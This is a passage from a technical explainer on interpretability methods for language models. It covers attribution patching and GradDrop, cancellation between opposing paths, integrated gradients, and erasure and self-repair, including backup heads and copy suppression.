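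Kramár and colleagues themselves treat the bounds as supporting arguments and rely on their experiments to show that GradDrop works.

### What GradDrop cannot detect

The path formula also shows that GradDrop fails when two routes with opposite effects pass through the same set of layers. The run for each layer $\ell$ keeps or drops both routes together, so GradDrop never separates them.

A neuron at an early token position may have no direct effect and influence the last position only through two attention heads in layer 7, with estimated effects of +0.80 and −0.79. The gradient combines these into a single layer 7 term of +0.01, so GradDrop can't drop one head without the other. In a 12-layer model, dropping the neuron's own layer or layer 7 gives zero, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is 0.10 / 11, or about 0.009, slightly lower than the AtP score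 of 0.01. If the measured effects through the two heads are +0.80 and −0.60, the neuron's true total effect is about +0.20, which both methods miss.

One could drop individual heads instead of layers, but this would take one backward pass per head, which is already 144 for GPT-2 Small. GradDrop improved the rank of the third Pythia neuron in the previous section, so the neuron's opposing paths must have differed in the layers they went through.

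GradDrop also fails when two layers each counteract the component completely. Suppose that both have a slope of −1 at the clean activation. The direct effect is −1.00, and the paths through the two layers contribute +1.00, +1.00 and −1.00, so the total is zero. Dropping either layer leaves −1.00 + 1.00, which is also zero, so all 12 runs return zero. With a full-sized change, however, the two layers may respond less strongly, adding back 0.50 and 0.30, for example, for a true total of −0.20. Only dropping both layers in the same run would reveal the direct effect, and a 12-layer model has 66 pairs of layers.

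### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP and AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They examined MLP neurons separately from the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. Recomputing the softmax affects only queries and keys, so for neurons the two methods differ only in GradDrop.

The evaluation counted the forward passes needed to compute the scores and then patch components in ranked order until the $K$ components with the largest true effects had all been found. With a perfect ranking, and if computing the scores took no passes, the total would be $K$. A single component ranked far too low can account for most of the total. If the neuron with the tenth-largest effect is in position 40,000, finding the top ten takes 40,000 passes. The measure therefore favours a method that repairs a few severe errors.

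On the city prompt, GradDrop recovered the neurons that had been missed worst, but it helped attention components less than the softmax correction did. Kramár and colleagues report that across their experiments, GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

The benefit is less visible by other measures. When the researchers summarised the compute needed over all values of $K$, with equal weight for each order of magnitude, GradDrop often looked worse than the softmax correction alone, because its extra backward passes add compute even when there is nothing to correct. When they required only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, the results showed that the false negatives remaining under AtP\* were a small minority. They did not assess false positives or how close the scores came to the true effect sizes, since patching corrects both. So we don't know how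 often GradDrop promotes components like the one in the second row of the table.

They also ran the methods on two larger sets of prompts. For attention components, they used the 120 pairs similar to the John and Mary sentence, and for neurons, 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an". GradDrop helped less here because cancellation varies between prompts. Suppose a neuron has an AtP score of 0.40 on nine prompt pairs and 0.01 on a tenth, where cancellation hides its effect. Its average score is 0.361. If GradDrop raises the tenth score to 0.10, the average becomes 0.370, which will hardly change the neuron's rank. GradDrop still needs the extra backward passes on every pair.

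The recommendations follow this pattern:

| | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention components | AtP with the softmax correction and GradDrop | AtP with the softmax correction |
| MLP neurons | AtP with GradDrop | AtP alone |

Kramár and colleagues hedge this with "probably" and warn against applying it to settings unlike theirs. The advice for many prompts relies on averaging, which doesn't help with a component that later layers counteract on every prompt. Two sets of prompts are also too few to generalise from with much confidence.

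Kramár and colleagues don't use GradDrop for edges. When every connection out of a component has its own score, opposing effects can already show up as separate edges. GradDrop would also multiply the compute needed to compare pairs of components, the most compute-intensive step, by up to $L$.

### A later test on Gemma

Few other researchers have tested GradDrop. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with components of a different size. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* does test AtP\*, on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. The test covers three layers of 14,336 neurons each and three tasks: sentences like the one about John and Mary, factual completion, and subject-verb agreement. Each method ranks a layer's neurons, and the researchers patch the top-ranked ones and keep the estimates for the rest. They then divide the sum of the absolute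 errors by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| | John and Mary | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP, no patching | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% |
| AtP ranking, then patching | 1.292% (2.61 s) | 1.725% (1.29 s) | 0.909% (1.67 s) |
| AtP\* ranking, then patching | 1.286% (3.46 s) | 1.721% (2.69 s) | 0.898% (2.62 s) |

Ranking with GradDrop lowered the error by at most about 1% of its value and took between a third longer and twice as long per layer.

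This is weak evidence against GradDrop, because moving a single neuron from position 5,000 to position 50 barely changes an error summed over thousands of neurons. In the paper's main experiments on the same model, ranking by AtP already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so GradDrop had few misses to correct. But the result suggests that severe cancellation was uncommon among these neurons.

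The paper's own correction did much better on this measure, with errors of 0.952%, 1.230% and 0.723%. It patches a representative sample of 64 neurons and shifts the estimates for all the other neurons by the sample's median error. Because those estimates all shift by the same amount, the correction improves the typical estimate but does little to identify a neuron whose effect is hidden by cancellation.

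### Keeping positive and negative contributions apart

Researchers working on image and DNA classifiers knew about the problem of opposing contributions before anyone used attribution patching. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between a network's output and its output on a reference input, and divides it among the input features. One of DeepLIFT's rules, RevealCancel, deals with contributions of opposite sign.

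Consider a neuron that computes $f(x)$ from a summed input. RevealCancel splits the change in $x$ from its reference value $x_0$ into the sum of all positive contributions, $\Delta x^+$, and the sum of all negative ones, $\Delta x^-$. It then works out how much each part changes the neuron's output, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and averages the two results. For the positive part, this is

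$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x_0+\Delta x^+) - f(x_0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+) - f(x_0+\Delta x^-)\big]$$

and the formula for the negative part swaps the two signs.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the rule with a network that has one nonlinear unit and computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2)$. Let $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 2$, with both reference values at 0. The output is 2. The input $i_1$ has a direct path with slope +1 and a path through the maximum with slope −1, so its gradient is zero. But setting $i_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, so the zero gradient is a false negative caused by cancellation.

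RevealCancel splits the unit's input into a positive part, +3, and a negative part, −2. The positive part raises the unit's output from 0 to 3 on its own and from 0 to 1 when the negative part is present, so its share is the average of these increases, 2. The path through the unit then contributes −2 to the final output and the direct path contributes +3, so $i_1$ gets a score of +1. The other input also gets +1.

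RevealCancel finds the input that the gradient missed, but it doesn't prevent all cancellation, because it still adds the signed contributions of the two paths (+3 and −2). It keeps positive and negative contributions separate only up to each nonlinear function. If the later layers were linear, a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +1.00 would still sum to zero. The score of 1 also differs from the effect of an ablation, which is 2 here, because the score divides the output fairly between two inputs that are both necessary.

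### Scoring whole paths

The most direct way to stop paths from cancelling is to score each one separately. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) does this for complete paths from a model's input to its logits. To remove a path, it subtracts the first component's output from the next component's input, recomputes only that next component, and passes the change in its output on to the one after it. It adds the resulting change at the end of the path to the final residual stream and measures how the prediction shifts. Every component off the path keeps its clean value. Because the method makes real changes instead of using slopes, it also avoids the linearisation error. In the running example, it would report −1.00 and +0.90 separately.

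GPT-2 Small has too many paths to score individually. In each layer, a path can bypass attention or go through one of 12 heads, and then bypass the MLP or go through it, which makes 26 options. The model's 12 layers give about $10^{17}$ paths, even without counting token positions. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backward from the logits and extend a partial path only if its score reaches a threshold. They assume that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends.

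This assumption can fail when contributions have opposite signs. If two extensions of a partial path contribute +0.80 and −0.79, the partial path scores about +0.01, and the search may abandon it before scoring the extensions separately. In their comparison with a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand, Brunello and colleagues also kept only paths that raise the correct token's logit, which excludes one side of every cancelling pair.

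For a benchmark that requires a score for each edge, they sum the scores of all paths containing that edge. If the sum included negative paths, positive and negative scores could cancel again, but without them an edge's score reflects only how it promotes the answer.

With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the edges in the hand-built circuit for sentences like the John and Mary one. A version that substitutes values from a second prompt came close to exact edge patching on the benchmark's main score for GPT-2 Small (2.24 against 2.30). On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.35, not far above the 0.28 of a random selection. They suspect that the search found too few edges there. The computation required rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Scoring paths may therefore be more practical for examining a component already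 under suspicion than for searching a large model.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients take a different approach. Instead of multiplying the change in activation by the slope at the clean value, they average the slope over the whole interval between the clean value and the replacement. For one component with everything downstream free to respond, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the result exact:

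$$\int_0^1 \nabla f(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt = f(a+\delta) - f(a)$$

In the running example, suppose the later layer adds back $0.99x - 0.09x^2$ when the stream has lost $x$. The slope of this repair is initially 0.99, but the layer adds back only 0.90 when the stream loses a full unit. After a fraction $t$ of the replacement, the slope of the total effect is $-0.01 - 0.18t$. Its average over the full replacement is −0.10, which equals the true total effect.

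Integrated gradients remove the error that makes cancellation harmful, but their score is still a signed sum, so it is zero when the true total is zero.

| Method | True total −0.10 | True total 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GradDrop, 12 layers | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Separate paths | −1.00 and +0.90 | −1.00 and +1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.10 | 0.00 |

A related method that takes less compute adds the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$ to the AtP score. In the example this term is −0.09, which again brings the score to −0.10 because the layer's response happens to be quadratic. Zhang and Wang compared both methods with measured patching. They averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, the error was 18.1% for AtP, 12.0% for the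 second-order correction, and 3.3% for integrated gradients with ten steps. Splitting the second-order correction into five smaller steps reduced its error to 3.0%. The single-step correction moved head 11 in layer 4 from 27th, its rank under AtP, to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the activation changes were too large for a second-order approximation. Integrated gradients reduced the error to 17.3%, and the five-step correction reduced it to 18.0%.

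All of GradDrop's runs use slopes at the clean activation, so they don't measure how the network responds to a large change. GradDrop can reveal that a small total comes from large path scores that cancel, but it can't determine the true total.

Integrated gradients are exact, but computing them is so slow that it largely defeats the purpose of using them instead of patching. Ten steps take ten backward passes for each component, whereas patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the true answer. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. In the Gemma test, applying integrated gradients with four steps to 256 selected neurons took about 73 seconds per layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons took 53 seconds on factual completion, 69 on agreement and 125 on the John and Mary task.

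Some methods reduce computation by moving the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and scoring all components along the way. They average slopes from a model in which everything else has changed too, so the scores no longer converge to the effect of ablating one component. *EAP-GP* (2025) is one of these methods, and it changes the route between the two inputs to avoid saturated regions, where the scores stop responding. Like the others, it sums opposing effects with their signs, so these can still cancel.

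## Erasure and self-repair in whole layers

The corrections in the previous section are meant to bring a score closer to the measured effect of an ablation, but that effect can itself be misleadingly small. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, the logit of the model's answer usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. The logit would be expected to fall by at least that much, and by more if the ablation also disrupted later layers. The drop and the direct contribution were well correlated only in the late layers.

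Later layers must have made up the difference, because a logit changes only if some layer writes something different into the residual stream or the final normalisation rescales the sum.

### Two toy models and a mixture

McGrath and colleagues illustrate two ways in which this can happen. An input $u$ sets an early component to $x = u$, and a later component adds $f(x,u)$ to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

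They then ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero. One answer is erasure, where the later component always writes the opposite of $x$:

$$f(x,u) = -x$$

The other is self-repair, where the later component does nothing until $x$ departs from its normal value:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For $u = 2$, the two functions give:

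| | $f$, intact | $y$, intact | $f$ when $x = 0$ | $y$ when $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both rows, removing $x$ has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of zero. Under erasure, the zero fairly describes the intact model, because nothing of $x$ remains in the output. Under self-repair, the zero is misleading, because $x$ supplies the intact model's whole output and the later component replaces it only when $x$ is removed.

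Self-repair also requires a route to $u$ that doesn't go through $x$. Transformers have such routes. If we replace an attention layer's output at the last token position, later attention layers can still read the relevant information from earlier positions.

A real network can show erasure and self-repair at the same time. Suppose $x = 2$, a later MLP layer writes $-0.5x$, and a later attention layer writes 0 in the intact model and 0.5 when $x$ is removed.

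| | Intact | $x$ removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early component | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| MLP layer | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Attention layer | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Output | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The later layers offset 1.5 of the 2.0 lost to ablation, 1.0 through reduced erasure and 0.5 through self-repair. To find this split, we need each later layer's contribution in both runs, because the output shows only the net drop from 1.0 before ablation to 0.5 after.

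Even that may not distinguish erasure from self-repair when a single component does both. Suppose one later layer contributes $0.5 - 0.75x$. It writes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 after the ablation, so its contribution again rises by 1.5. The contribution is linear in $x$, so the layer's behavior doesn't change at zero, where we would say that erasure ends and self-repair begins. The position of zero also depends on the metric, and would move if we compared the token's logit with a rival answer's instead of the vocabulary average.

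Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is generally of this straight-line kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much 81 later components (neurons and other single directions in the weights) contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81, the contribution depended reliably on the step, and 52 of those opposed the effect of the altered neurons. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of a component's range, whereas the toy self-repair function would have produced a jump.

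This is good evidence that those components were already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only a single task and selected components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. An attention layer that switches on when an earlier one fails could still exist elsewhere.

### How the Chinchilla experiment measured compensation

The model in the experiment by McGrath and colleagues belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt joins a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner" and "professionally plays the sport of", and leaves the model to supply the object. (The dataset may really have been Known-Facts, a smaller collection that Ahmad and colleagues also used and that has exactly 1,209 records.)

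For each prompt, the researchers first ran the intact model. They passed each attention and MLP layer's output at the last position through the unembedding, with the final normalisation factor fixed at its value from that run. This gave each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token. They then ablated one layer, measured every layer's contribution again, and repeated this for each layer.

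They replaced the ablated layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. The replacement is an output the model really produces, unlike the simpler choice of all zeros, which a layer never outputs in normal use. Resampling is noisy, because a single replacement may happen to favour the right answer or disturb the model in some irrelevant way, so they averaged over 15 replacement prompts. On average, the ablated layer's contribution fell to roughly zero.

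To get the total compensation after ablating attention layer $k$, they summed the changes in all later contributions:

$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\big[\tilde d(a^l) - d(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\big[\tilde d(m^l) - d(m^l)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a layer's direct contribution in the intact run, $\tilde d$ is its contribution in the ablated run, and $L$ is the number of layers. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP comes after its attention. When they ablated an MLP layer instead, both sums started at $k+1$.

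If the normalisation factor doesn't change, the total effect of the ablation is the lost contribution plus the compensation:

$$TE_k = -d(a^k) + CE_k$$

In the mixed example, this is −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5. A positive $CE_k$ can come from reduced erasure, self-repair or both.

### Where in the model compensation occurred

McGrath and colleagues first looked at single prompts. In one, they ablated attention layer 18, which had strongly promoted the answer, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had been pushing the answer's logit down and now pushed less, so the same run showed both halves of the mixed example.

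Over the full dataset, compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly, so there was little direct effect to restore. The last layers contribute directly but have few or no layers after them to compensate. In the layers between, compensation was larger on prompts where ablation removed a larger contribution. This relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

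That figure measures how well a line fits the data, not how much of the loss later layers restored. If later layers restored exactly half of what each ablation removed, a line with a slope of 0.5 would explain 100% of the variance. The slope measures the amount restored, and it was below one for every layer after layer 13, so restoration was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up about 70% of the lost logit.

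At 70% compensation, ablation can rank layers in the wrong order by their direct contributions. A layer that contributes 2.0 has a total effect of only −0.6, so it would rank below a layer that contributes 0.8 with no compensation. A small error would not bring a gradient score to zero, however. The indirect effect is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3 times the total, so by the error rule derived earlier, a gradient that captured the compensation would have to overestimate it by 43% to do so. The neurons in Pythia-12B that AtP missed had direct effects 5 and 12 times their totals, so their effects cancelled much more completely than those of an average middle layer here.

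The source of the compensation shifted with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more. By layer 22, the MLP response was a much better predictor than the attention response, and at layer 23 it made up almost the whole response. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but their own breakdown shows that it mostly reflects MLP layers erasing less. The experiment's best statistical evidence for compensation therefore supports the first toy function, while the evidence for the Hydra effect itself comes from ablations in earlier layers.

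DeepMind trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been the leading explanation for compensation, since a network that often loses parts in training might learn to work without them. The experiment shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout has some influence.

### What the readout leaves out

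The experiment measures whole layers, so opposite changes in two heads of the same layer partly cancel, as they do in GradDrop. It therefore can't show which heads respond, or whether the same heads respond on different prompts.

The readout also measures only each layer's direct effect on one token's logit. An attention layer may supply information that later layers use for something else, and the method would not detect whether anything replaces that information when the layer is ablated. McGrath and colleagues do not establish whether the Hydra effect restores such information or only the logit.

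A direct contribution can also be an artefact of erasure. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer transformer in which one first-layer head writes a vector that six of the eight third-layer heads then remove, typically cancelling 91% of it together. To check that these heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted its output from the later heads' input. With this change, 91% of the vector remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

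On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this first-layer head appears in the direct readout to favour "bottom" over "top". The readout was nearly the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text. The head's output points partly toward "bottom" whatever the prompt is, and later heads usually remove it. In the compensation measure, ablating such a head would look like a large loss followed by a large recovery, although the model never used the head's output to choose the word.

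The Chinchilla experiment tested only one model, on factual recall. Some studies of other kinds of network suggest that compensation is more widespread, but not universal. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped and then recovered over the following layers, but in the TabPFN models it typically did not recover when an early layer was skipped. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether later layers merely react to being disturbed. It compares removing a block from an image model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

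### Adjacent layers in newer models

Researchers can also look for erasure without ablation by checking whether later layers write in the opposite direction to earlier ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for seven families of open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a preprint from September. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

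In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the output of the layer immediately before it. The average similarity was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, and was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

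A similarity of −0.2 is far from zero for vectors this long. Layer outputs in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and the similarity between two random vectors of that length has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less spread out than random vectors, so the researchers also compared adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens. Those similarities had a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.2 six standard deviations away.

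The models learn this opposition. In OLMo 7B, there was no sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and then strengthened. Most of it came from the MLP layers, whose outputs opposed those of both the previous MLP layer and the preceding attention layer. The outputs of attention layers tended to align with one another.

Negative similarity alone doesn't prove that one layer responds to another, since both could be reacting to the same text. Patrawala and colleagues therefore rescaled one layer's output in the input to the next, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer opposed that output more strongly as the scale increased, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output, the similarity became positive, most clearly in the earlier layers, which means the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

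This resembles the single component that writes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 after an ablation, and it casts doubt on a sharp distinction between erasure and self-repair in these models. But cosine similarity measures direction, not amount, and the curves cover only five random tokens per layer. The researchers also caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the positive similarity may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

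They then asked which parts of a layer's output the next layer removes. For this they used the next layer's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives, and took the eigenvectors of its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^{\mathsf T})$. If $q$ is one of these eigenvectors, with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$q^{\mathsf T} J q = \lambda$$

A small change of size $\epsilon$ along $q$ therefore has size $(1+\lambda)\epsilon$ along $q$ once the layer has added its response. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes the change completely, 0 means it adds nothing along $q$, and 0.5 means the change grows by half.

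Patrawala and colleagues examined 50 cases in which adjacent layers opposed each other and 50 in which they did not. For each case, they took the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer had written most. Where the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the next layer removed some parts of the output completely and strengthened others. In the other 50 cases, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The 50 eigenvectors account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's output, so the result describes only its most prominent parts.

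The earlier example of cancellation used invented slopes of −0.80 and −0.95, but slopes of that size evidently occur in real models, at least along some directions.

### How far the results agree

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied erasure in a third way, by comparing each layer's output with the entire residual stream it was added to. They did this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and on ten school-level maths problems. After the earliest layers, the outputs opposed the stream through most of the first half of the model. This reversed abruptly around the middle, and later layers reinforced the stream.

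| | Model | Measure | Where later layers wrote against earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla 7B | Contribution to the top token's logit | Mainly late MLP layers |
| Patrawala and colleagues | Five of seven open families | Similarity between adjacent layers' outputs | Mainly the first two-thirds |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Similarity between a layer's output and the stream | Most of the first half |

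In all three experiments, layers in an intact model counteracted the output of earlier layers. In the Chinchilla and adjacent-layer experiments, MLP layers did most of this, and the response was roughly proportional to what the earlier layer wrote.

The results disagree about depth, possibly because they come from different measurements. The logit of one token corresponds to a single direction among thousands, so a late MLP layer can lower the top token's logit while reinforcing most of the residual stream. A layer can also reverse a fifth of the previous layer's output without changing the part that promotes "baseball". The similarities in the newer models therefore can't confirm or contradict the 70% figure.

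Earlier researchers found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that compensate when others are removed, yet Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2. Compensation therefore doesn't require that opposition. They suggest that dropout may explain the absence, since both GPT-2 and Phi-3 include it. If so, dropout may prevent one form of erasure, although people once suspected it of causing compensation. However, these two models also differ from the others in ways besides dropout.

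When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of later layers changed relatively little, although the skipped layer mattered for the prediction. This is roughly what we would expect if there were little compensation late in the model. But they measured the change relative to the size of each layer's whole output, and a change that is small on that scale could still restore much of one token's logit.

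Repeating the Chinchilla measurements on the newer models would resolve this. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) comes closest so far. It sets the output of one layer at a time to zero, measures how much the readout for the correct token rises at each later layer, and reports compensation in OLMo-1B. Its score is the largest average rise among all pairs of layers. The score shows that some later layer responds, but it doesn't distinguish reduced erasure from self-repair, and picking the largest of many values makes a positive result more likely.

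## How models compensate for a missing attention head

Researchers found the first known case of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, the year before the Chinchilla experiment. It involved single attention heads rather than whole layers.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, a task they call indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

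Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, perform most of the final step. At the last token, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They are numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the layer first and then the head, both counted from zero. Two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who received the bag. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

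Other heads had made up most of the loss. Leaving aside heads that already had another role in the circuit, Wang and colleagues picked the eight whose effect on the logit difference now exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They call these the backup name movers. In the intact model, the eight behave in different ways:

| Backup heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like a name mover |
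| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first mention of the repeated name and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of the repeated name |

The label "backup" doesn't fit all eight heads. Ablating the name movers can't change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third. Any change in the measured effect of these two heads must come from the later MLP layers or the normalisation, which Wang and colleagues recomputed.

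The two negative heads also changed: one lowered the right name's logit less than before, and the other, 10.7, now raised it. The circuit therefore seems to show both kinds of compensation, with some heads adding more to the right name's logit and others subtracting less. However, Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the heads they could test in the circuit respond in proportion to the lost signal and don't switch on.

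### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains why head 10.7 weakens. On ordinary text, the head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the prompt. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

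To measure how much of the head's behaviour this description covers, they removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' own logits. On a large sample of web text, this reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

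In the sentence about John and Mary, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" earlier in the prompt and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is much weaker, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. The repair is a side effect of the head's usual function, which is the same in both cases.

McDougall and colleagues also estimated how much of the self-repair in this task comes from the negative heads. They measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$) ablating the name movers, and defined a head's share as

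$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Suppose a head's contribution rises from −1.0 to −0.2 while the contributions of all later heads rise by 2.0 in total. Its share of the increase is then 0.8 / 2.0, or 40%. The two negative heads together had a share of 39%, almost all of which McDougall and colleagues attribute to copy suppression. The denominator is the net change across later heads, so it excludes any repair from the final normalisation, and heads whose contributions fall after the ablation increase the other heads' shares.

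When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Backup heads raise the logit of whatever they attend to, but they attend to the predicted name less. Removing the name movers reverses both shifts in attention, so the negative heads lower the correct name's logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", by removing it from the name movers' outputs as later heads received them. Most backup heads still contributed about as much as before. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output affected attention slightly more than this direction did.

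*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also separates the two responses. It removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, one by one from Pythia-410M. With each removal the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, until almost no suppression was left after the tenth. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and subtracted their direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded. Backup heads must therefore depend partly on something else that changes in a full ablation, perhaps the output of layers in between.

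### Single heads on ordinary text

Sentences about who gave what to whom are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution to it. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and its replacement contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

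This measure includes everything that offsets the loss, both reduced erasure and heads that take over. It also includes the final normalisation, which the sum of layer contributions in the Chinchilla experiment leaves out. If the head was promoting the correct token, a negative result means the later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

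"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. It replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. For many heads, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head had directly contributed to it. The same was true in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. Any one head contributes little on most tokens, so a second measurement used only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. On those tokens, the model still compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

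On average, repair was partial. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for identifying the heads in a circuit, because heads differ so much in importance that even a large fractional error rarely makes an important head look unimportant. This mistake is more likely for borderline heads and in narrow tasks in which repair may be complete.

Repair varies widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were repaired on average, but on many tokens the repair was far smaller or far larger than the contribution lost. When repair exceeds the loss, removing the head raises the correct token's logit. For the other two heads, the size of the contribution had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

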